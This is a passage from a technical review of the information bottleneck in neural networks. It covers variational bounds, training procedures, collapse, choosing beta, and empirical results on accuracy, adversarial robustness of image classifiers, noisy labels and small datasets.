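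Label smoothing, a common training trick, also moves a classifier along the rising segment. It replaces the training label with a mixture of the label and a uniform distribution over all classes. *Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck* (Kudo, 2025) treats a class drawn at random from the network's predicted probabilities as the representation Z. With ten classes and 10% smoothing, a network that fits its targets perfectly draws the correct class 91% of the time, which gives 2.60 bits on both axes. A network that fits its targets perfectly without smoothing lands on the corner.

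Kudo trained networks on two photograph datasets with label smoothing from 0 to 90%, and all of them fell on the curve for the training data. On 10,000 photographs labeled by several people, some codes beat label smoothing. Kudo suggests this is because uniform smoothing ignores which classes resemble each other. Kudo also argues that label smoothing avoids the trivial codes, but its sampled output is not much richer than they are, since it amounts to the label with random errors.

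### An experiment with handwritten digits

Kolchinsky and colleagues tested the theory on MNIST, a set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. Their encoder reduced each image to two numbers and added Gaussian noise. They estimated I(X;Z) from the distances between the codes. They trained 20 networks at each β and kept the one with the best score.

They found only three kinds of solution with the original objective. At β = 0, the network predicted the labels almost perfectly and kept about 8 nats (11.5 bits) about the image. Once β was above zero, the codes gathered into ten tight clusters, one per digit, at the corner of the curve. Above β ≈ 0.45, all the codes collapsed into one cluster that carried no information. In theory this should happen at β = 1, and they attribute the difference to practical problems such as imperfect optimisation and errors in estimating I(X;Z).

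The squared objective gave intermediate solutions, with ten clusters at β = 0.05, six at 0.2, three at 0.5 and one at 2. The groupings had no obvious meaning. One run at β = 0.5 put the digit 1 in one cluster, 7 in another and the other eight digits in the third, and other runs grouped the digits differently. That grouping carries about 0.92 bits, less than the theoretical prediction of 1 nat (1.44 bits) at this β, so the network's code was on the curve but was not the best one for its objective.

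Rodríguez Gálvez and colleagues saw similar steps with other convex functions. Performance stayed on plateaus as β changed, and the plateaus matched the number of clusters. They had no proof of why this happens.

### Labels that are almost determined

Real labels contain some noise, so it matters whether the results break down as soon as the input stops determining the label exactly. They do not. Kolchinsky and colleagues measure the noise by ε, the sum of the absolute differences between the actual joint distribution of X and Y and one in which each input has a single label. If a fraction q of the labels deviate, ε = 2q. They then define

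γ = −3ε log₂ ε + 5ε log₂ K

For any β strictly between 0 and 1, the optimal code's I(X;Z) is at most γ/(1 − β) below H(Y) and at most γ/β above it. With ten classes and one label in a thousand deviating from the usual one, γ is 0.087 bits, so at β = 0.5 the solution is within 0.17 bits of the corner. The random-blank codes are within γ of the curve at every level of compression. If a classifier always predicts the usual label, its layers can differ by at most 0.025 bits in the information they carry about the label.

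These are worst-case limits, and they loosen quickly as more labels deviate. If one label in a hundred deviates, the optimum at β = 0.5 could be 1.3 bits from the corner, a large part of 3.32 bits. The guarantee also weakens as β approaches 0 or 1. When annotators disagree heavily, the guarantee rules out very little, and the original objective may trace out a useful curve.

### Why trained networks still change gradually

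The solution to the exact problem jumps from one point to another, but the solution to the most widely used trainable version does not. *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) uses an encoder that maps each input to a Gaussian distribution over codes. Instead of I(X;Z), it penalises the rate, which is the average KL divergence from this distribution to a fixed reference distribution, r(z). The rate is an upper bound on I(X;Z). On MNIST, the best results came at β between 0.001 and 0.01, where the rate was roughly 10 to 100 bits, far above the 3.32 bits at the corner.

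In *Flexible Variational Information Bottleneck*, Kudo, Ono and colleagues (2024) replaced the decoder's log-probability with a quadratic approximation and solved this simplified loss exactly. The best encoder gives each class its own cloud with variance β, centred at a distance from the origin proportional to √(1 − β), so the centres move towards the origin as β increases. For ten classes, their formulas imply a rate of 4.5 log₂(1/β) bits.

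| β | Rate, bits | Distance between cloud centres, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 29.9 | 44.5 |
| 0.1 | 14.9 | 13.4 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.5 |

The rate changes smoothly with β, but I(X;Z) declines only when β is large enough for the clouds of codes to overlap substantially. At β = 0.01 and β = 0.1 they hardly overlap, so the code identifies the digit and nothing else, and I(X;Z) is 3.32 bits in both cases, which is the corner that the exact theory predicts. The rate exceeds I(X;Z) by the KL divergence between the actual distribution of codes, which is ten tight clusters, and the single broad Gaussian used as the reference.

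This gradual behaviour depends on both the Gaussian encoder and the fixed reference. If r(z) could match the ten clusters, the rate would equal I(X;Z) and the jump would return. The jump would also return if the encoder could produce a distribution of any shape, because it could then divide the reference Gaussian into ten equally likely regions and assign one to each digit, which identifies the digit at a rate of log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits. The MNIST experiment of Kolchinsky and colleagues fits this account. Their encoder also used Gaussian noise, but their estimate of I(X;Z) involved no fixed reference, and their solutions jumped.

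The simplified solution is only a rough guide to real networks. Alemi and colleagues found that errors rose sharply once β passed about 0.01, where the information fell below 3.32 bits, but the formula gives a rate of 30 bits at that β. Measured curves also depend on the decoder. Kudo and colleagues raised the prediction term for a three-digit task by rescaling the decoder's confidence, without changing Z.

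This loss already changes gradually with β, so squaring its penalty brings little improvement. Kudo and colleagues compared the two penalties on five datasets and found average accuracies of 92.22% with the ordinary penalty and 92.23% with the squared one.

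## How can a neural network be trained with a bottleneck penalty?

The three-update algorithm keeps a table with a row for every possible input, so it cannot handle photographs or encode an input missing from the table. A neural encoder removes the table, because one set of weights produces p(z|x) for any x. The two information terms are still impractical to compute exactly. I(Z;Y) depends on p(y|z), the true distribution of the target given a code, and I(X;Z) depends on p(z), the distribution of codes over all inputs. Computing either distribution exactly requires averaging the encoder over every possible input.

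Alemi and colleagues replaced both distributions with approximations that are easy to evaluate, chosen to give a lower bound on the true bottleneck objective. Their method, the variational information bottleneck (VIB), trains the network to maximize this bound.

### The two bounds

The information about the target is

I(Z;Y) = H(Y) + average of log p(y|z)

where the average runs over inputs and labels from the data and codes from the encoder. Now let a second network, the decoder, supply its own forecast q(y|z). Its average log-probability falls short of the correct one by a KL divergence:

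average of log p(y|z) = average of log q(y|z) + average KL[p(y|z) ‖ q(y|z)]

A KL divergence is never negative, so dropping it leaves a lower bound:

I(Z;Y) ≥ H(Y) + average of log q(y|z)

The derivation in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) writes out the dropped term, which is the decoder's error. A weak decoder therefore makes a code look less informative than it is. Training can ignore H(Y) because the labels fix it. The remaining term is the negative cross-entropy, and cross-entropy is the usual loss for classifiers.

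For the compression term, Alemi and colleagues put a reference distribution r(z) in place of p(z). The rate is then

average KL[p(z|x) ‖ r(z)] = I(X;Z) + KL[p(z) ‖ r(z)]

so it is an upper bound on I(X;Z), and its gap is the mismatch between the actual codes and the reference. Alemi and colleagues used a standard Gaussian for r(z), with mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction. This gap is why the rate was so far above I(X;Z) in the ten-class calculation of the previous section.

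Together the two bounds give a loss to minimise:

loss = average of [−log q(y|z)] + β × rate

Tavakoli and Bose (2026), in *What Should an Information Bottleneck Encoder Learn?*, prove a lemma that gives the exact relation between this loss and the original objective:

loss = H(Y) − [I(Z;Y) − βI(X;Z)] + average KL[p(y|z) ‖ q(y|z)] + β KL[p(z) ‖ r(z)]

Training can therefore lower the loss by improving the objective or by shrinking a gap between the two. β penalises codes for the information they carry and also for any difference between their distribution and the reference r(z). A more flexible r(z) reduces the second penalty. Tavakoli and Bose fit the reference's mean and variance to the codes, and Fischer (2020), in *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck*, gave his VIB models a learned mixture of 240 Gaussians as the reference.

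### One training step

The encoder usually outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each coordinate of the code, and the code is a random draw from that Gaussian. Training needs the slope of the loss with respect to the encoder's weights, and a random draw has no obvious slope. The reparameterisation trick, which Alemi and colleagues took from earlier work on autoencoders, moves the randomness outside the network:

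z = μ(x) + σ(x) × ε, with ε drawn from a standard Gaussian

For a fixed ε, z is an ordinary smooth function of the weights. The distribution of ε doesn't depend on the weights, so the slope computed from a single draw is correct on average. With a standard Gaussian reference, the KL divergence for each input also has a closed form, in nats:

KL = ½ Σ (μᵢ² + σᵢ² − 1 − ln σᵢ²)

One step of training goes as follows:

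1. Take a small batch of examples (x, y).
2. Run the encoder on each x to get μ and σ.
3. Draw ε and compute z = μ + σε.
4. Run the decoder on z and record −ln q(y|z), the penalty for its forecast of the true label.
5. Compute the KL divergence from μ and σ.
6. Average −ln q(y|z) + β × KL over the batch, and adjust the weights of both networks to lower it.

Suppose the encoder gives an image the means (1, 0) and standard deviations (0.5, 1). The first coordinate adds ½(1 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.386) = 0.82 nats to the penalty. The second adds nothing, because its distribution matches the reference and so carries no information about this image. If the sampled noise ε is (0.6, −0.4), the code is (1.3, −0.4). If the decoder then gives the right label a probability of 0.8, the prediction error is −ln 0.8 = 0.223 nats. Adding β times the penalty gives a loss of 0.231 at β = 0.01 and 0.305 at β = 0.1.

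The slope of the KL term is 1 with respect to the first mean and 0.5 − 1/0.5 = −1.5 with respect to the first standard deviation. The penalty therefore pulls the mean towards zero and increases the noise, with a strength proportional to β. The prediction error opposes these changes where they would remove detail that helps the decoder.

After training, Alemi and colleagues averaged the decoder's predictions over 12 samples of the code. At good values of β, a single sample was enough. At β = 0, the network's noise shrank almost to zero, making it nearly deterministic.

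### Collapse

An encoder can always bring the rate to zero by mapping every input to the reference distribution. The code then carries no information about the input, so the decoder can do no better than predict the class frequencies. With ten equally common classes, the loss is ln 10, or 2.30 nats. If β is large enough, no encoder the network can represent achieves a lower total loss, and this collapsed solution is optimal.

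In the exact theory, this threshold is β = 1 when the input fully determines the label, but real networks collapse at much smaller values. Tavakoli and Bose trained separate VIB networks at eight values of β on each of four datasets, using 5,000 images from each dataset. The table gives averages over ten runs for two of the datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes).

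| β | MNIST accuracy | MNIST rate, nats | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 rate, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 95.9% | 14.6 | 58.0% | 20.8 |
| 0.036 | 94.5% | 6.2 | 54.2% | 6.5 |
| 0.134 | 91.1% | 3.8 | 41.9% | 2.4 |
| 0.259 | 86.3% | 2.9 | 26.7% | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 67.7% | 1.9 | 10.3% | 0.0 |

A remark by Wu and colleagues plausibly explains the difference between the datasets. A network with limited capacity cannot predict the labels perfectly, so the labels are in effect noisy even when they are correct, and noisy labels lower the threshold. Fischer and Alemi (2020), in *CEB Improves Model Robustness*, found the same pattern with a closely related loss. They trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 at values of β equivalent to 0.007 to 0.73, and every network above about 0.27 did no better than chance. On ImageNet, a set of about a million photographs in a thousand classes, their smaller networks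 all failed at β = 0.5, but a deeper one trained successfully at that value after they switched off another regulariser and slowed the learning.

Collapse can also be a failure of training. The penalty takes effect before the decoder has learned to use the code, and an encoder pushed into ignoring its input can get stuck there, as in the three-update algorithm. Tavakoli and Bose's results include both this kind of collapse and collapse that is close to the best available solution. They compared VIB with a two-stage method that trains a classifier without any penalty, freezes it, and then fits a small compressor and decoder to its output at each β. On CIFAR-10 at β = 0.5, the two terms of the test loss add up to 2.304 nats for the collapsed VIB and 2.300 for the two-stage method, so the collapsed solution was almost as good. On photographs of house numbers at β = 0.259, the totals are 2.15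 for VIB and 1.97 for the two-stage method, so ordinary training missed a clearly better solution.

### Choosing β

The standard way to choose β is to train one network at each of several values, usually evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, and keep the one that does best on held-out data. A value that works for one problem is a poor guide to another, because the same β produces different rates on different problems, as the table shows. For ImageNet, Alemi and colleagues chose β = 0.01, which gave a rate of about 45 bits per image, compared with more than 10,000 bits with no penalty. On MNIST, they also noticed that the best values of β were roughly those at which averaging over several draws of the code stopped helping. This might allow β to be tuned on the training data alone, but they did not pursue the idea.

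Sweeping over β takes a lot of computation, so several methods share work between values of β. The two-stage method roughly halved the total training time. It relies on a theorem that if the frozen features keep all the information about the label, a compressor placed on top of them can reach the optimum at every β. It helped mostly at strong compression, where VIB was collapsing. At equal measured rates above about 3 nats, networks trained end to end on a single dataset had lower prediction error. A single network can also take β as an extra input. At β = 0.5, such networks averaged 45% accuracy over the four datasets, against 28% for separately trained ones, though they took longer to train. Kudo and colleagues' flexible version, whose simplified loss has an exact solution, trains once without β and applies it afterwards by rescaling.

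Annealing addresses the training failure by starting with almost no penalty and raising it to full strength once the decoder has learned something. On CIFAR-10, Fischer and Alemi kept the penalty negligible until training accuracy passed 20%, then raised it to its target over one pass through the data. On ImageNet they raised it steadily over the first 12,000 steps. This made strongly compressed networks much easier to train and did not seem to hurt the final result. Annealing cannot help when β is above the threshold, because collapse is then the correct solution.

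The third approach fixes a target rate, as in the constrained form of the problem. A training program can enforce the target by adjusting β as it goes:

β ← max(0, β + step size × (measured rate − target))

β rises while the code is over budget and falls while it is under. A budget in bits is easier to reason about than a bare multiplier, since ten equally common classes need at least 3.32 bits. The budget applies to the rate, however, so with a poorly matched reference the code may hold far less information than the target suggests.

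### Penalising only what the label does not explain

Fischer's conditional entropy bottleneck goes after that mismatch. It penalises only I(X;Z|Y), the part of I(X;Z) that the label does not account for:

minimise I(X;Z|Y) − γI(Z;Y)

With γ = (1 − β)/β, this objective has exactly the same optimal encoders as the original, so γ = 1 corresponds to β = 0.5. The bound differs because the reference is now r(z|y), with a separate distribution for each label. The penalty is the average KL divergence from p(z|x) to the reference for the correct label. The gap in the bound is the mismatch between p(z|y) and r(z|y).

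In the worked example, suppose the reference for the correct label has mean (0.8, 0) and the same standard deviations as the encoder. The penalty is then 0.2²/(2 × 0.5²) = 0.08 nats, compared with 0.82 under VIB. Moving an image to the centre of its class adds nothing to the penalty, wherever that centre lies. Only the training loss uses the label-specific references, so the network can classify a new image without its label.

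Fischer and Alemi's simplest version takes an existing classifier, adds Gaussian noise of variance 1 to the output of its second-to-last layer, and learns one centre per class. Averaged over the noise, the penalty is half the squared distance from that output to the centre for the input's class. Under VIB with the same noise, it would be half the squared distance to the origin.

The penalty's value is also easy to interpret. When the input determines the label, the penalty can fall to zero, and any value above zero is an upper limit on the unneeded information in the code. The VIB rate can be interpreted this way only if the designer knows I(X;Y) and the reference fits. Fischer and Alemi argue that their bound is tighter, which is convincing for a single Gaussian reference, but the advantage should shrink as the VIB reference becomes more flexible. Fischer compared the two methods with the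 240-part mixture on photographs of clothing. At β = 0.5, both kept ln 10 (about 2.3) nats of information about the input, but his conditional models were still more accurate.

*Rethinking the Information Bottleneck* (2026) uses a simple example to argue for conditional penalties in general. Let the input be two independent coin flips, C and N, and suppose one encoder outputs C and the other outputs N. Both keep 1 bit about the input, so any penalty that depends only on I(X;Z) is the same for both. A penalty conditioned on C distinguishes them, because given C, the first encoder keeps no further information and the second still keeps 1 bit. If C is the target, the prediction term already distinguishes them, which is why Fischer's objective and the original one agree. The argument is stronger when C is some other variable, such as the hospital that produced a scan.

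### Changing the noise or dropping the reference

Dropout, a common regulariser, sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training. Achille and Soatto's *Information Dropout* (2016) instead multiplies each activation by random noise, and the network computes the amount of noise from each input. For units whose output is either zero or positive, the reference distribution is uniform on a logarithmic scale, so the penalty on an active unit depends only on its noise, not on the size of its value. Doubling the noise lowers the penalty by ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats. The reference distribution cannot be normalised to a total probability of 1, so the penalty measures information only up to an unknown constant.

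The nonlinear information bottleneck of Kolchinsky, Tracey and Wolpert (2019) has no reference distribution at all. With Gaussian noise, the codes of N training inputs form a mixture of N Gaussian clouds, and the distances between pairs of clouds give an upper bound on the information:

I(X;Z) ≤ −average over i of ln [ (1/N) Σⱼ exp(−KL[p(z|xᵢ) ‖ p(z|xⱼ)]) ]

If the clouds form ten tight, equal and well-separated groups, the bracket is 1/10 for every input and the bound is ln 10, the exact value. Computing the bound requires comparing every pair of inputs. In practice the sum runs over a batch, and the estimate cannot exceed the logarithm of the batch size, which is 4.6 nats for 100 examples.

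A kernel is a fixed function that measures the similarity of two data points. Alemi and colleagues credit Chalk, Marre and Tkačik with independently finding the VIB bound in 2016 and using kernels in place of a deep network. Chalk, Marre and Tkačik's training procedure had to process the whole dataset at each step, which limited the size of the dataset. Matrix-entropy methods apply a kernel to the codes instead. They compute the similarity of every pair in a batch, scale the resulting matrix so that its eigenvalues sum to 1, and take the entropy of those eigenvalues. Ten tight, well-separated groups of equal size give ten eigenvalues of 0.1 and an entropy of 3.32 bits. The calculation needs neither noise nor a reference distribution, so it works on ordinary deterministic networks, but the result depends on the width of the kernel. The entropy describes how the codes cluster, while the actual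 I(X;Z) may be infinite for a noise-free network.

The table applies each penalty to the ten-class solution at β = 0.1, where each class has its own compact cloud and I(X;Z) is 3.32 bits.

| Method | Basis of the penalty | Value, bits |
|---|---|---|
| VIB | distance from one Gaussian shared by all inputs | 14.9 |
| Conditional entropy bottleneck | distance from one Gaussian per class | 0 |
| Information dropout | relative size of the noise | known only up to a constant |
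| Nonlinear bottleneck | distances between pairs of codes | 3.32 |
| Matrix entropy, with a suitable kernel width | eigenvalues of a similarity matrix | 3.32 |

### Does VIB assume the wrong Markov chain?

The bottleneck problem assumes the chain Y–X–Z, in which the code Z depends on the target Y only through the input X. A trained VIB model predicts Y from Z alone, as if the chain were X–Z–Y. In *On the Difference Between the Information Bottleneck and the Deep Information Bottleneck*, Wieczorek and Roth (2020) argue that requiring both chains to hold is very restrictive. By the data processing inequality, the two together force I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y), so only sufficient representations would qualify and there would be no trade-off between compression and prediction.

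Their reply is that the method can do without the chain Y–X–Z. Assuming only X–Z–Y, they derive

I(Z;Y) = H(Y) + average of log p(y|z) + I(Y;Z|X) + L(Y;Z|X)

Here the average is taken over y and z drawn separately for each x, as in VIB training. L is the lautum information ("mutual" spelled backwards), which is mutual information with the two distributions in the KL divergence swapped. Neither extra term can be negative, so VIB's objective is still a lower bound. Both terms are zero when Y–X–Z holds, and their size measures how badly it fails. Wieczorek and Roth conclude that the essential requirement is only that Z does not depend directly on Y, which is weaker than the original chain. If Z did depend directly on Y, it could simply copy Y.

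A simpler answer keeps the original assumption. During training, x and y come from the data and z comes from an encoder that receives only x, so Y–X–Z holds automatically. The decoder approximates p(y|z), and the bound stays valid however poor that approximation is. *Deep Variational Multivariate Information Bottleneck* (Abdelaleem, Nemenman and Martini, 2023) builds this separation into its framework with two graphs, one for how codes arise from data and another for a model that would generate data from codes. The objection therefore doesn't undermine the training method, but it does apply to anyone who treats the encoder and decoder as a single model of how the data arose, because the labels in that model can follow a different distribution from the real ones.

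## Does the penalty improve classifiers?

The bottleneck penalty often raises a classifier's accuracy on new data by a percentage point or two, and by more when training examples are scarce. It can also do harm, particularly when many training labels are wrong. Early papers also reported that it protected networks against deliberately altered images, but most of that protection disappeared under stronger attacks.

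### Digits and ImageNet features

Alemi and colleagues first tested VIB on MNIST, with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, a 256-dimensional code and a linear decoder. They ran the same architecture with other regularisers, including label smoothing and the confidence penalty, which increases the loss when predictions are too certain. They also listed an earlier paper's results with these regularisers.

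| Training method | Test error, their runs | Test error, earlier paper |
|---|---|---|
| No regulariser | 1.38% | – |
| Dropout | 1.34% | 1.40% |
| Confidence penalty | 1.36% | 1.17% |
| Label smoothing | 1.40% | 1.23% |
| VIB, β = 0.001 | 1.13% | – |

MNIST has 10,000 test images, so VIB made 25 fewer errors than the unregularised network, but only 4 fewer than the earlier paper's confidence penalty. Alemi and colleagues attribute the gaps between the two columns to slightly different training settings. For the confidence penalty that gap is 0.19 points, nearly as large as VIB's whole advantage over the baseline, so the experiment is not enough to rank the regularisers. Alemi and colleagues wrote that a ranking would take much more experimentation.

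The experiment does show that the penalty regularises. When β was very small, the network made more errors on test images than on training images. Letting more information through the code kept raising I(Z;Y) on the training set, but not always on the test set.

For ImageNet, "Deep Variational Information Bottleneck" trained a new VIB classifier on the second-to-last layer of Inception-ResNet-v2, an already trained network that classified 80.4% of the validation images correctly. With β = 0.01 the new classifier reached 80.12%, with a rate of about 45 bits per image, a figure that depends on the reference distribution. Without the penalty (β = 0) it reached 78.87%, and a deterministic version reached 78.75%. Adding new layers to the trained network therefore lowered accuracy by about 1.6 points, and the penalty recovered most of that loss, but no version beat the original network.

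### Larger networks and altered photographs

Fischer and Alemi trained 86 complete networks on ImageNet, most of them with the conditional entropy bottleneck, which measures each code against a reference for its own class. The networks had 50 or 152 layers, and some were twice the usual width. They were trained with and without AutoAugment, which randomly distorts training images. For each design, Fischer and Alemi trained one baseline and ten bottleneck networks, with penalty weights equivalent to β between 0.27 and 0.00005. The best bottleneck network beat its baseline by 1.2 points in the standard designs without AutoAugment and by up to 1.8 points in the wide ones.

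The bottleneck was tuned more than the baselines. Each baseline was a single run with settings from the AutoAugment paper, while the bottleneck result was the best of ten runs, chosen on the same clean test images used to measure the gain. This selection might add a few tenths of a point, so it probably does not explain the whole difference. But the baselines had no tuned regulariser to match the bottleneck, so the gain might not be specific to compression.

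Fischer and Alemi then tested the same networks on ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, snow and JPEG artefacts, at five strengths each. The bottleneck networks made fewer errors on these images too, although their β had been chosen for accuracy on clean images. For the 50-layer network without AutoAugment, the error under Gaussian noise fell from 71.3% to 65.4%, while the error on clean images fell by only 1.2 points. On ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 natural photographs that commonly fool such networks, the penalty reduced errors by at most 3 points, and they stayed above 80%.

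Fischer tested a subtler distribution shift, or difference between training data and later data, using CIFAR-10.1, a second test set for the ten classes of CIFAR-10. A network with a stronger penalty, equivalent to β = 0.5, scored 97.51% on the original test set and 93.6% on the new one. With β = 0.007, the scores were 97.06% and 91.9%. The stronger penalty therefore gave an advantage of 0.45 points on the original set and 1.7 on the new one. This is weak evidence because it compares only two networks, each the best of three on the original test set, but it agrees with the ImageNet-C results.

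There is much less evidence about calibration, which is whether a model that is 80% confident is right 80% of the time. Alemi and colleagues plotted two-dimensional codes for MNIST and found that the decoder was unsure in the regions between classes. A well-calibrated model should be unsure about ambiguous inputs, but the plot does not measure whether the decoder's probabilities are correct. Fischer and Alemi's robustness tests count errors, so they do not measure calibration either.

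### Adversarial attacks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, to make a classifier fail. The fast gradient sign attack uses the network's weights to compute how each pixel affects the loss, then moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises it. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many such steps and keeps the image within a fixed distance of the original. A bottleneck might help against these attacks because its noisy code tends to lose small, idiosyncratic changes to the image.

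The first results looked good. Alemi and colleagues used an attack that searches for the smallest change to an image that causes an error. On MNIST it fooled the ordinary network and the dropout network every time, while VIB networks classified many of the altered digits correctly over a broad range of β. On ImageNet they took 30 photographs that the VIB classifier got right and tried to get each classified as a "soccer ball". This worked on 17 of the 30 with the VIB classifier and on all 30 with the deterministic classifier and the unmodified network. The VIB classifier misclassified the other 13 as something else. The changes needed to fool it were about three times as large as for the unmodified network, and were often visible.

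On MNIST, VIB networks resisted the attack even when β was almost zero and the code was hardly compressed, which did not fit the explanation that compression made them robust. Alemi and colleagues attributed this result to the approximately quadratic form of their encoder and decoder, since quadratic classifiers can resist attacks better than linear ones.

Fischer and Alemi reported a stronger result on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training, the standard defence, trains a network on attacked images but lowers its accuracy on clean ones. A well-known network trained this way scored 87.3% on clean images, while an ordinary network scored 94.4% and the bottleneck networks scored between 93.9% and 95.1%. Many of the bottleneck networks also beat the adversarially trained network under the kind of PGD attack it had trained on. The ordinary network scored 8% under that attack.

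These networks had no batch normalisation, a standard layer that rescales activations using statistics of the training batch. When it was added, the bottleneck networks' accuracy under attack rarely exceeded 10%. An ordinary network with batch normalisation scored 97.3% on clean images, so the claim that the bottleneck networks gained robustness without losing accuracy holds only against a baseline that was about 3 points less accurate.

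Fischer and Alemi's result depends on the attack having found the harmful changes that exist. Gradient attacks can miss them when the loss surface is flat or jagged around an image, a problem called gradient obfuscation. Fischer argued that his networks did not have this problem, because adversarial images made with two other networks fooled them even less often than direct attacks did. But images made with other networks are usually a weaker test, and their failure does not rule out harmful changes.

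Korshunova, Stutz, Alemi and colleagues (2021), in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*, repeated the tests with stronger attacks. They first reproduced VIB's large advantage on MNIST under the fast gradient sign attack, but the VIB networks' accuracy was too high to be credible. Pixels ran from 0 to 1, so an attacker allowed to change each by 0.5 could turn every digit into the same grey square, leaving any classifier right at most about 10% of the time. The VIB networks did better than that, so the attack was failing to find changes that would fool them.

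They then ran PGD with a limit of 0.2 per pixel from many random starting points. The accuracy of the VIB networks fell to zero as the number of starting points grew. With a limit of 0.1, VIB could be less robust than the ordinary network.

Korshunova and colleagues trained ten networks at each setting on CIFAR-10, left out the runs that collapsed, and attacked the rest with a combination of methods designed to cope with unreliable gradients. Each pixel could change by up to 8 of its 255 brightness levels. The ordinary networks scored zero. The conditional bottleneck networks' scores varied widely between random seeds, with a best of 15.8%. Some of these networks were clearly better than the baseline, but the researchers could not explain why the seeds differed so much and called the overall evidence inconclusive. They trained their own, smaller networks, so they did not directly test Fischer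 and Alemi's, but the earlier figures can no longer count as evidence of strong robustness.

A toy problem shows why compression need not produce robustness, even in simple cases. Each input consists of two numbers. The sign of the first always gives the label, and its size can be anything up to 10, so a small change rarely flips the sign. The sign of the second matches the label only 90% of the time, and its size never exceeds 1. An ideal code would carry one bit, the sign of the first number. The VIB classifier used both numbers, and an attacker could fool it by shifting the second by 1. Korshunova and colleagues do not know whether the training algorithm or the approximate objective was at fault. They also point out that the loss never penalises errors on altered inputs, so the network need not keep its decision boundary away from the training images.

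They suggested combining a bottleneck with adversarial training. *IB-RAR* (2023) applies a bottleneck term to selected layers and reports that this makes adversarially trained networks more robust.

### Wrong labels

The bottleneck objective rewards information about the recorded label, whether or not the label is correct. If an annotator mislabels some cats as dogs, a code that identifies those cats scores higher than one that does not.

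Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *Is the Information Bottleneck Robust Enough?* that VIB can do worse than no penalty when some labels are wrong. On CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels wrong, an ordinary 34-layer network scored 77.8% and VIB at β = 0.01 scored 73.8%. With half the labels replaced at random, the ordinary network scored 79.4% and VIB scored 10%, which is chance.

That collapse was more likely a failure of training than the result of too large a β. By Wu and colleagues' rule, the threshold for this amount of noise is at least 0.2, provided that each image has a clear true class, and the β of 0.01 is far below that. Annealing or a smaller β might have prevented the failure.

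LaT-IB trains two encoders, one meant to hold information about correct labels and the other information about errors. It first trains briefly on all the examples. It then sorts them by whether their labels are probably correct, probably wrong or uncertain, based on how well each label fits and how much the two encoders disagree. Finally, it trains both encoders with a compression penalty and a penalty on the information they share once the label is known.

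The table gives accuracies on photographs labeled by human annotators. CIFAR-10N has several sets of labels, and the "worst" set contains the most errors. ProMix, a method for learning from noisy labels, here corrects the labels before VIB training begins.

| Method | CIFAR-10N, combined labels | CIFAR-10N, worst labels | CIFAR-100N | Animal-10N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIB | 86.1% | 73.8% | 53.3% | 76.3% |
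| ProMix, then VIB | 92.4% | 91.2% | 63.9% | 85.5% |
| LaT-IB | 94.2% | 88.0% | 63.6% | 88.5% |

LaT-IB far outperforms plain VIB in every comparison, but ProMix followed by VIB beats it by 3.3 points on the noisiest labels and slightly on CIFAR-100N. On Pubmed, where the task is to sort a network of linked scientific papers by topic, LaT-IB scored 72.2% with 40% of the labels randomly wrong, while an ordinary graph bottleneck scored 62.7%.

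Compression may not explain much of this gain. Huang and colleagues found that their method did better as β decreased, which suggests that most of the gain came from sorting the examples. In their main results, they tried a range of β values only for their own method, so plain VIB may also have been poorly tuned.

They also report better resistance to adversarial images, but they tested with only the fast gradient sign attack, which Korshunova and colleagues had shown to be misleading for bottleneck models. For the two-stage methods, they attacked both the label-correcting network and the VIB network, which makes that comparison harder to interpret.

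### Small training sets

The best-controlled evidence for the penalty comes from experiments with few examples. *Rethinking the Information Bottleneck*, the paper that argued for conditional penalties, adds two KL terms to the loss. One compares codes with a single Gaussian, as in VIB, and the other compares them with a Gaussian for the correct class. The centres of the class Gaussians are equally far apart.

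Its main test uses BloodMNIST, a set of small images of blood cells in eight classes. The networks use the same architecture, data splits and training schedule, and the strength of every regulariser was chosen on validation data. Center loss, the strongest competitor, penalises the distance from each code to the centre of its class. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for the eight classes, over five runs.

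| Regulariser | 11,959 training images | 160 training images | 32 training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong weight decay | 93.0% | 62.2% | 43.9% |
| Dropout | 93.1% | 63.3% | 45.2% |
| Label smoothing | 93.1% | 65.1% | 45.7% |
| Center loss | 93.8% | 68.9% | 46.8% |
| Two KL penalties | 94.7% | 71.3% | 48.0% |

In a separate set of ten runs, the network without any of these regularisers scored 92.9% with all the data, 63.5% with 160 images and 45.3% with 32. The two penalties improved these scores by 1.6, 8.7 and 3.4 points respectively. The gain at 32 images is only slightly larger than the spread between runs.

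The second penalty adds little. With 160 images, the class-specific penalty alone reached 71.8% and both together reached 72.2%, a difference smaller than the variation between individual runs. Center loss resembles the simplest conditional bottleneck without its noise, and its good results suggest that much of the benefit comes from pulling each class together.

On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in a hundred classes, the gain with 20 images per class was smaller. Accuracy rose from 56.0% to 58.0%, and center loss did equally well. The method also helped outline blood vessels in photographs of the retina. On one dataset with 20 training images, the overlap between predicted and true vessels rose from 0.556 to 0.583, but the ordinary VIB penalty alone achieved nearly all of this gain.

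The comparison is fair, but it makes the method look easier to use than it is. The 160-image experiments still used the full validation set of 1,712 labelled images to tune the penalties. A hospital with only 160 labelled images could not do this, and a hospital that also had the other 1,712 would do better to train on most of them.

### Penalties on human-readable concepts

Some classifiers first predict human-readable concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then predict the class from them, so a user can inspect and correct the concepts. Their weakness is leakage, in which the concept scores also carry other information about the image that the class predictor learns to use. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* penalises the information that the concepts contain about the input, and applies two versions of this penalty to six families of such models.

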